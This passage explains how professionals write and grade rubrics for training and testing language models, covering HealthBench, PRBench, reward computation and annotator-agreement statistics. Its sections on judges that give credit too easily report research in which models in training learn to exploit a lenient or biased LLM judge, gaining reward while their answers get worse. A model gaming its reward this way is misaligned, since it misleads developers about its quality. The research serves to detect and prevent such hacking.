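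Akyürek and colleagues also use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1. It adds the total size of the possible penalties to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the tenancy answer scores (3 + 4) / (10 + 4) = 0.5. This helps when a group of criteria contains only penalties, because the usual formula would divide by zero. But it also gives an empty answer 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding every penalty, while the usual formula gives it 0. Published rubric scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

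### What writers and graders need to be good at

Rubric writers need professional knowledge, and often local knowledge too. A tenancy lawyer from one country could confidently write a wrong rubric for another. PRBench's questions cover 114 countries and territories, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, has a separate category for answers that do not fit local guidelines, regulations or access to care.

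Writers also have to turn standards they apply without thinking into criteria that someone else can check. An experienced lawyer may see at once that an answer is practical, but "gives practical advice" is too vague for a grader to check. "Tells the tenant to ask in writing for an itemised list" is too narrow, because it leaves out any other practical advice an answer might give. A good writer finds the few specific points that separate good answers from bad ones, which is a different skill from writing a good answer.

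Sharma and colleagues tested two ways of making criteria clearer. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised agreement between LLM judges and people by one to three points on a 100-point scale. Having a language model expand and reword the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, probably because the new wording changed their meaning or emphasis.

Language models can still write useful criteria if they start from an expert's answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on HealthBench, a medical test described below, using different sets of criteria. It scored 34.8 percent with criteria written by doctors, 35.9 percent with criteria a language model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0 percent when the language model had no reference answers. In this experiment, the expert's knowledge mattered more than who turned it into a checklist. A developer with good demonstrations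 may therefore be able to derive part of a rubric from them cheaply.

Graders mainly need to be literal and consistent. If the answer tells the tenant to "ask the landlord for a list", it has not met the criterion about asking in writing, even though the advice is sensible. One specialist may give credit for what the answer obviously meant while another does not, and the same answer would then get different marks.

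Graders agree less when they can give partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement between LLM judges and people was 72 to 76 on the same 100-point scale for yes/no marks, and 53 to 57 when "partially satisfied" was an option. Some of this drop is automatic, because three options give graders more ways to differ. A writer can usually avoid the problem by splitting a criterion into two yes/no criteria.

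### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, made rubrics written by professionals a standard way to test language models. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the company developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It consists of 48,562 criteria and 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. The users in these conversations include both patients and health professionals.

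A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30 percent of the criteria they used had negative points.

OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes:

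- emergencies
- missing information
- uncertainty
- health care in different parts of the world
- work with medical records
- the user's level of expertise
- how detailed the answer should be

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions, so a developer can see, for example, that a model does well on accuracy but leaves out important steps. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, makes it easier to compare strong models.

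OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. To find out whether it could replace physicians as a grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians mark whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, most of them marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the pairs.

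The remaining 77.5 percent overstates how well they agreed, because 77 percent of all the marks were "met". A grader who marked everything as met, without reading a word, would match about 77 percent of the doctors' marks. OpenAI therefore used a measure called macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. For each of the two it calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and then takes the average. For "met", $TP$ is the number of cases that both the grader and the doctor marked as met, $FP$ is the number that only the grader did, and $FN$ is the number that only the doctor did. In 100 cases, the lazy grader would get $154/177 = 0.87$ for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of only 0.44.

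GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the judgments and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against the doctors, and 0.681 for the doctors against one another. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent, both among doctors and between GPT-4.1 and doctors. By this standard, the LLM judge is as good a grader as another doctor. But doctors usually disagree for different reasons in different cases, while an LLM judge may make the same mistake every time. This matters a great deal once a model is training on the judge's scores.

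Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in the doctors' strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual doctors hardly changed the overall rate of disagreement, so replacing graders would do little to reduce it.

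Improving the questions might reduce disagreement slightly more. Compared with conversations where nothing was uncertain, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked important information or had an ambiguous phrase, but no higher when medicine had no clear answer. The doctors could apparently agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, as long as they knew what the patient was asking. Even so, missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

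### What HealthBench scores have shown

OpenAI also had doctors write answers to the questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored lowest. Doctors could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models scored higher than the doctors. This doesn't prove that the models gave better medical advice, because a rubric gives an answer credit for each point it mentions, and a busy doctor writes down only the points that seem to matter. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports also tended to score somewhat higher.

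The best models' scores doubled within a year, but averages hid weak answers. When a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst answer scored about a third lower than its average. Later tests have also tried to correct for answer length. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on questions from clinicians.

Other people can reuse a rubric without consulting the experts who wrote it. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google, collected the AI-written summaries at the top of the results, and used GPT-4.1 to grade them against the doctors' criteria. The summaries earned 38.2 percent of the available points overall, 54.2 percent for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. The low completeness score may be partly unfair, since the doctors wrote their criteria for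 a chatbot's reply and the summaries averaged 283 words.

Reuse also spreads any mistakes in the criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares HealthBench Professional's criteria with published medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Another 67 had no basis in the guidelines, and 9 concerned questions on which, according to the guidelines, experts had not agreed. A language model made these comparisons, people checked some of them, and a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient. But if any of the 28 are real errors, a model loses points on them for giving correct advice.

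### Law and finance: PRBench

Scale AI, which sells data annotation, built PRBench in 2025 with 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance. The legal writers all had a law degree, and the finance writers had a master's degree, a professional qualification in investment analysis or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on questions that they or their clients would ask in practice, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, 19,356 in total. In about 30 percent of the tasks, the expert had a conversation with a model before asking the question whose answer would be graded.

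A second expert reviewed each task, and software checked whether the criteria followed the rules. Someone who had not worked on the task then judged whether each criterion was justified, and approved 93.9 percent of them. Agreement was much lower when experts applied the criteria. Two experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the three LLM judges tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, averaging about 0.60. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.54.

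The figures of 93.9 percent and 0.59 differ partly because the first is a raw percentage and the second corrects for agreement by chance. They also differ because approving a colleague's criterion is easier than deciding whether several pages of legal advice satisfy it. A project manager who checks only whether experts approve of the rubric will miss problems that appear when two people grade with it.

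When PRBench appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only 0.39 on its hardest finance tasks and 0.37 on its hardest legal tasks. They often reached the right conclusion without showing enough reasoning for another professional to check it. A single overall rating would probably not have revealed this, since the answers looked complete.

### How rubric marks become a reward

In reinforcement learning, the score takes the place of the reward model's number. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge marked every answer against that prompt's criteria. The training algorithm, a common one called GRPO, then compares each answer with the others:

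$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 scores. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that none of them meets, has no effect on the comparison because it adds the same amount to every score. A rubric is therefore useful for training only while the model sometimes meets its criteria and sometimes doesn't. Rubrics don't go out of date in the same way as preference rankings, because a judge can apply them to new answers, but they stop being useful for training once the model always meets their criteria.

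Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up the points, perhaps because the judge could account for things that fixed weights miss. But it loses a main advantage of a rubric, because the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the reward.

### Judges that give credit too easily

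A model in training will exploit any mistake the judge regularly makes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria for which the judge had just started giving credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

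| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Late in training with the weak judge, the model mostly learned to get credit it did not deserve. Its reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving. But the medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

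Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The tenant's question shows what each kind looks like:

- In 36 percent, the criterion asked for several things and the answer had only some of them. An answer mentions ordinary wear but never contrasts it with damage.
- In 35 percent, the judge filled in something that the answer did not state. An answer says to "get everything in writing", and the judge assumes that this includes a list of deductions.
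- In 29 percent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. An answer discusses local courts, and the judge accepts this as saying that the rules vary from place to place.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions, so better wording would help with either judge. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing addresses the largest group of mistakes. Preventing the others requires precise wording, because a judge can easily accept any mention of local law as meeting a criterion such as "addresses local law".

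In real training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. They trained a small model on HealthBench twice, once with a normal judge and once with a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after normal training, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

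Models learn to exploit some of a judge's biases sooner than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words after 116 steps and a bonus for self-praise after 478. The favoured words already appeared slightly more often in good answers, so ordinary training made them more common, while self-praise appeared more often in bad answers. In two of the eight experiments, the model never learned to exploit the bias. A short trial run may therefore fail to reveal a serious flaw in the judge.

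### Rubrics that leave something out

Even with a perfect judge, a model can satisfy the whole rubric and still write a bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. Using the medical rubrics, the three models chose the answers from after training for 85.8 percent of the prompts, but when they judged overall quality without a rubric, they chose the answers from before training for 78.4 percent.

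The trained model had learned to make more claims, including more false ones. In ratings without a rubric, on a seven-point scale, its scores rose by 1.1 points for completeness but fell by 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

The rubrics encouraged this because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or too long. For example, the lawyer's rubric penalises one kind of invented deadline but not an invented court, form or fee.

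These results may overstate the problem for rubrics written by professionals. The training rubrics came from an automated collection and had no criteria with negative points. HealthBench puts more weight on correctness and on things to avoid (22.5 percent), but three quarters of its weight still rewards an answer for including something. Language models judged overall quality, and the researchers did not repeat their training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

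Even when the right criterion is in the rubric, easier ones can outweigh it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, point out that a model soon learns to write fluently and follow a format, but may keep missing the one requirement that determines whether the answer is useful. If judges give graded marks, small improvements in style can then count for more than that requirement. Their method multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1 - P)^2$, where $P$ is how fully the model's better answers already meet it. The factor is 0.01 for a criterion met at 90 percent and 0.36 for one met at 40 percent, so the neglected criterion gains much more influence. The method beat the best fixed weights in all 18 comparisons, by about 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. However, it shifts weight towards what is difficult, which isn't always what the expert considered important.

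Developers can also use a stronger judge, which costs more but removes most wrong credits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. It also recommends regularly grading the same answers with a second, stronger judge. If one judge is more generous, the gap between their marks stays constant. If the training judge's marks rise while the other's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training starts.

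None of these methods reveals the criteria an expert forgot to write down. To find them, someone has to read the trained model's answers and add criteria for the new faults. Rubric writing is therefore less of a one-time job than it first appears, because the writer's most valuable work may come after the model has started to exploit the first version.

### The market for professionals

The companies that supply this work now recruit large numbers of doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report, says the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person per day across all of Mercor's training work, whether people work a full day or only an hour or two.

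Advertised rates for specialists go much higher. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported a wide spread between professions, including a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. The company offering the work seems to matter as much as the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count of public listings by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, found that typical rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The listings show the rates offered, not what contractors earn or how many hours of work they get.

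Rubrics are expensive to write even at moderate hourly rates. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2,800 hours behind *ResearchRubrics* would cost $280,000 for 101 prompts, more than half the price of the typical smaller preference contract that Lambert describes. Sharma and colleagues looked for writers with a strong scientific or technical background who were good at designing and evaluating tasks, and let them choose subjects they knew, but the writers were not specialists in each subject. That is a sensible way to save money on general research questions, but a rubric for drug doses or tenancy law needs a writer who knows the subject well enough to notice errors.

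## How the quality of each kind is checked

Managers often check annotators by giving several of them the same item and counting how often their answers match. This works for preference rankings and rubric scores, where everyone chooses from the same short list, such as "C or D" or "met or not met". Managers have to check demonstrations and adversarial prompts in other ways because annotators don't choose these from a list.

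### What an agreement figure measures

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who answer at random also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their usual mix of answers but never looked at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

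Suppose two annotators agree on 73 percent of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree by chance half the time, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Now suppose two graders agree 85 percent of the time on whether a rubric criterion is met, and each marks it as met 90 percent of the time. They would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. Kappa is then only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, although the raw agreement is 12 percentage points higher than for the comparisons.

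The counts for 200 answers show where the graders differ.

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: met | 165 | 15 |
| First grader: not met | 15 | 5 |

The first grader failed 20 answers, and the second failed only 5 of those. They would have agreed on about 2 by chance. The graders agree that most answers meet the criterion, but they hardly agree on which ones don't.

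Statisticians dispute whether such a low kappa is fair. Graders may agree because they correctly see that most answers meet the criterion, and kappa treats that agreement as luck. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84.2 percent of the time on whether a trial assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials assigned them to individuals. The researchers recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88 for the same judgments. With two options, chance agreement under AC1 is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "met" marks. For the rubric criterion this is 0.18, which gives an AC1 of (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.82.

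The same 200 pairs of marks therefore give a score of 0.17 or 0.82, depending on the formula. AC1 can be too high. The evaluators had an AC1 of 0.78 when classifying the trials' designs, although Zec and colleagues say these evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. A rubric grader who passes every answer would benefit in the same way. Since developers often use rubrics to find faults, they should look at the table of counts before relying on either score.

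Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. With plenty of data, alpha is practically the same as kappa in the two examples above, but it also works with any number of annotators, missing answers and graded scales. Suppose two reviewers rate the severity of five red-teaming results from 0 to 4, and their pairs of ratings are 0 and 1, 1 and 1, 3 and 3, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4. Treating the ratings as unrelated labels gives an alpha of 0.50. Using the squared distance between them gives an average observed disagreement of 0.4 and an expected disagreement of about 4.5, so alpha rises to 0.91 because the reviewers' two disagreements are only one step each. An alpha for severity is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says how it counts small differences between ratings.

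### What a vote can fix

If every comparison has one right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, their agreement reveals their accuracy. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

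Two extra votes per comparison cut the error rate from 16 to 7 percent, and a panel of five would cut it to about 3 percent. But a developer with money for 3,000 votes can get either one vote on each of 3,000 comparisons or three on each of 1,000.

OpenAI mostly used single labels for InstructGPT because of the cost, as Ouyang and colleagues explain. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic similarly hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. This is reasonable for training data, where independent mistakes tend to average out. Having several people vote on each label is more useful in a test set, where there are fewer items and each wrong label distorts the result.

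A vote cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with links that did not work. Three workers who never click the links are likely to make the same wrong choice. This raises their agreement, so the calculation above overestimates their accuracy.

The calculation also fails if there is no single right answer. Suppose 84 percent of people prefer answer C to answer D, the rest prefer D, and nobody is making a mistake. Two randomly chosen people will again agree 73 percent of the time. Researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the minority is wrong or wants something else.

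A manager can't check demonstrations by counting how many writers gave the same answer. If three lawyers each answer the tenant's question, one may begin with ordinary wear, another with the itemised list and the third by asking where the tenant lives. All three answers may be good, and there is no way to take a majority or an average of them. The manager can take a vote on a single fact, such as whether the landlord has 14 days to return the deposit, because that is a yes-or-no question. The manager can also have other people rank the three answers or mark them against a rubric, but that means collecting another kind of data to check the first. Nearly identical answers should worry the manager, since the lawyers may have pasted them from the same chatbot.

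Similar submissions from red teamers are usually a sign of waste. If ten annotators all get the model to produce a fake invoice by mentioning a bookkeeping course, the developer has paid ten times for one discovery. Agreement is useful later, among the independent reviewers who read the conversations and decide whether the model broke a rule.

### Checks that suit each kind

| Kind of data | Main checks | What the checks can miss |
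|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Expert review and blind comparison | Mistakes the expert would also make |
| Preference rankings | Repeated labels and gold questions | Biases that most annotators share |
| Adversarial prompts | Success, severity and coverage | Dangers that nobody put in the plan |
| Rubric scores | Agreement on each criterion, and validity | Faults that no criterion mentions |

An expert who reviews a demonstration can judge whether it is correct and well written, but not whether it improves on what the model already produces. To test that, a developer can show a second expert the demonstration and the model's answer to the same prompt, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better. If experts prefer the demonstrations only half the time, training the model to imitate them will probably achieve little. The test needs a fair number of prompts, because even if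 experts prefer the demonstration in 60 of 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points either way and the true advantage could be close to zero.

Managers need severity ratings for adversarial prompts because a rude joke and a convincing forged invoice each count as one success in the attack success rate. With the ratings, they can compare the serious failures with the list of planned topics to see which topics still need work.

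For rubric scores, managers should calculate agreement separately for each criterion. Under the lawyer's revised rubric, one grader may award only the 5 points for ordinary wear, while another awards only the 3 for local rules and the 2 for the itemised list. Their totals match, but they disagree on all three criteria. Averaging agreement across criteria can also hide problems. If graders agree 95 percent of the time on nine criteria and 50 percent on a tenth, the average is still above 90 percent, even though they would agree as often on the tenth by tossing coins.

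Graders can agree closely on a criterion that isn't valid, meaning it doesn't measure what the developer cares about. They would agree almost perfectly on whether legal advice "contains more than 300 words", but length is a poor measure of its quality. To test validity, a developer can ask experts to choose the better of two answers without seeing the rubric, then check whether their choice also scored higher on it. The rubric in the previous section that a medical model learned to satisfy while its answers got worse overall would have failed this test.

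### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a manager mixes in with ordinary work. For preference rankings, the manager might pair a correct answer about deposits with one claiming that a landlord may always keep them. For rubric scores, the manager might show an answer that plainly states a deadline, along with the criterion that forbids stating one. An annotator who gets these wrong has probably misunderstood the instructions or stopped reading.

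Guessers can pass a short test. If the pass mark is 75 percent and each question has two options, someone who guesses has a 14 percent chance of passing with eight questions and a 2 percent chance with 20. But an annotator who is right 84 percent of the time, like those in the voting example, would fail the longer test about 9 percent of the time. Managers should therefore review an annotator's other work before dismissing them over one bad score.

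Teams that collect preference rankings also need to keep testing their annotators, because someone who passed an entry test may later adopt a quicker but worse way of working. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift, a gradual change in how people label, as a common source of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

The hardest part is choosing questions whose answers are known. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google project in which more than 100 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. A safety expert also gave each conversation a "gold" label, which five other experts verified. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority view in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe,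 and in 4 percent the reverse happened.

If a manager had used these conversations as gold questions, an annotator who always sided with the majority would have failed about a third of them. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because if people made only independent mistakes and were usually right, a majority of more than 100 would almost never be wrong. More likely, the experts, who write the guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, were applying a stricter standard. Gold questions can teach annotators such a standard if the instructions explain it, but otherwise they penalise people for failing to guess the company's policy.

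Gold questions are of little use for checking demonstrations or adversarial prompts, because neither task has one expected answer. A manager can still set trial tasks and have an expert mark the results, as OpenAI did when it chose its annotators for InstructGPT.

### How OpenAI screened its annotators

Customers' prompts for InstructGPT sometimes touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI wanted contractors who would notice harmful content and respond to it well. Ouyang and colleagues describe the four-part test OpenAI used to screen them.

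| What candidates did | How OpenAI assessed it | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text that could cause strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed nuance | Average of the researchers' marks, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
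| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | Candidates' own assessment | None |

OpenAI treated the cut-offs as flexible and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results. It wanted a team that could cover many communities but could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it included the question about cultural groups.

OpenAI could score candidates' flags and rankings on the test by calculating agreement, but a researcher had to read and mark the written answers. The test did not require candidates to make a model fail, which fits with the project not collecting adversarial prompts for training.

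The cut-off for rankings was demanding. Candidates for InstructGPT had to agree with the researchers roughly as often as researchers had agreed with one another in earlier OpenAI work on summaries, a different task. Ouyang and colleagues cite that earlier rate, about 73 percent, for comparison.

### The agreement rates of 2022

The contractors who passed the test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired contractors from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether people who had supplied no training data would like the model too. These unscreened contractors agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time (±1.3 points).

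Screening evidently did not make contractors agree more, but that doesn't mean the unscreened contractors were better judges. They may have compared answers that differed more in quality, or relied more on simple cues such as length. People chosen for their sensitivity to nuance might also see more reasons to disagree. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the difference in agreement hardly affected the main result.

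Anthropic's figure from the same year was about 63 percent. If we treat all three figures as agreement on choices between two equally likely options, the kappas are 0.45 for OpenAI's screened contractors, 0.55 for the unscreened ones and 0.26 for Anthropic. Bai and colleagues call their agreement poor, but it measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers rather than with one another, and it is based on only about 320 examples. They also suspected that these examples were unusually difficult or unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

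Anthropic had also chosen its workers differently. It assumed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well, so it spot-checked their writing instead of their choices. It mainly checked the roughly 20 people who had by then produced about 80 percent of the data. The 63 percent agreement rate gives some reason to doubt that good writing guarantees good judgment, but Anthropic did not test the assumption directly. Its open definitions of "helpful" and "harmful" also made disagreement more likely.

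Despite the low agreement, the data were useful. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if many of the workers' mistakes were independent and training averaged them out.

### When people really disagree

Whether a developer should try to reduce disagreement among annotators depends on what it wants to learn. Kirk and colleagues argue that disagreement is noise when annotators follow detailed guidelines, but may be what a study is meant to measure when annotators use their own definitions. They ask developers to state which approach they intend, because the same 63 percent agreement rate could indicate a problem with the annotation under the first approach but be a useful result under the second.

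*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides evidence that people want different things from a model. About 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose. At the start of each conversation, they saw up to four responses and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Preferences differed even among people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists. Participants broadly agreed that facts and clear writing mattered, but were widely divided on how much a model should reflect their values.

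The most popular model among participants in the United States had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three other models picked at random. Chance alone would give 25 percent, so people did share some tastes, but most still preferred another model. It therefore matters who gives the ratings. When 100 white participants chose the model, the average result for the whole population was good, but participants who were not white were worse off than when a representative sample chose, a difference that a majority vote would have hidden.

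Which group of raters appears most consistent also depends on the statistic, so comparisons between groups need the same caution as a single kappa. In the DICES project, Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which covers safety tests of AI for mental health, attributes the disagreement it found to different frameworks and norms rather than to demographic differences. More training might not remove such disagreement, because each expert may be correctly applying a defensible standard.

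Developers can keep this information by storing every annotator's answer instead of only the winning one. They could then train a model that adapts to different users, or give more weight to the people a response affects most, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text about minority groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that collecting varied opinions is not enough if training reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

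### When annotators contradict themselves

Some disagreement between raters is just careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They say that even with more than 100 ratings per conversation, separating sincere differences from mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor items needs more work.

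A better test is whether each person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM data for pairs of almost identical prompts and responses that the same person had rated. In 136 of the 683 pairs, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The rate for the median annotator was 56 percent, and the overall rate was lower because some consistent annotators supplied a large share of the pairs.

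In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers judged that in 25 of these, people were unlikely to have a real preference about the content. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to form an opinion on the spot. One annotator was shown a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model and rated it 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task or careless reading.

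These examples weaken the argument that every difference in PRISM is a difference in values, though they may exaggerate the problem. Participants rated several responses side by side, so a greeting could have received a lower score because the other responses were better that time. A ranking would have been less affected by this than a score.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

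This inconsistency affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore also remove lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

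They also argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which remained among people who had passed attention checks. They could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographic or psychological traits, so a manager could not solve the problem by recruiting different people.

A manager can estimate how much disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators by having them repeat a small share of the items. Suppose two annotators disagree on 27 percent of comparisons, and annotators contradict themselves on 20 percent of the comparisons they repeat a week later. About 20 points of the disagreement would then exist even if everyone had the same tastes, and stable differences would add only about 7. If annotators almost never contradicted themselves, nearly all 27 points would come from stable differences.

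Stable differences can still come from the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean reassuring, and each may apply that meaning consistently for months. Splitting a broad question sometimes helps. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69 percent of the time about which answer was more helpful and 67 percent about which was safer, but only 62 percent when one choice had to cover both. A manager can also ask annotators for their reasons. If an annotator prefers the answer that only tells the tenant to see a lawyer because they think "helpful" means avoiding legal risk, the manager should clarify the instructions before counting that choice as a mistake or a difference in values.

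## Experiments that collect the same judgments in different formats

Rewording a question can change how often annotators agree, and changing the format could also change which answer they prefer. Someone who rates two answers separately may not give the higher score to the one they would choose side by side. A developer who picks a format for convenience may therefore also influence which answer annotators favour.

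### Lawyers who scored and compared legal documents

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included revising an indemnification clause and preparing questions for prospective jurors. For each task, the model wrote documents at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by prompting it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, such as precision and depth of analysis.

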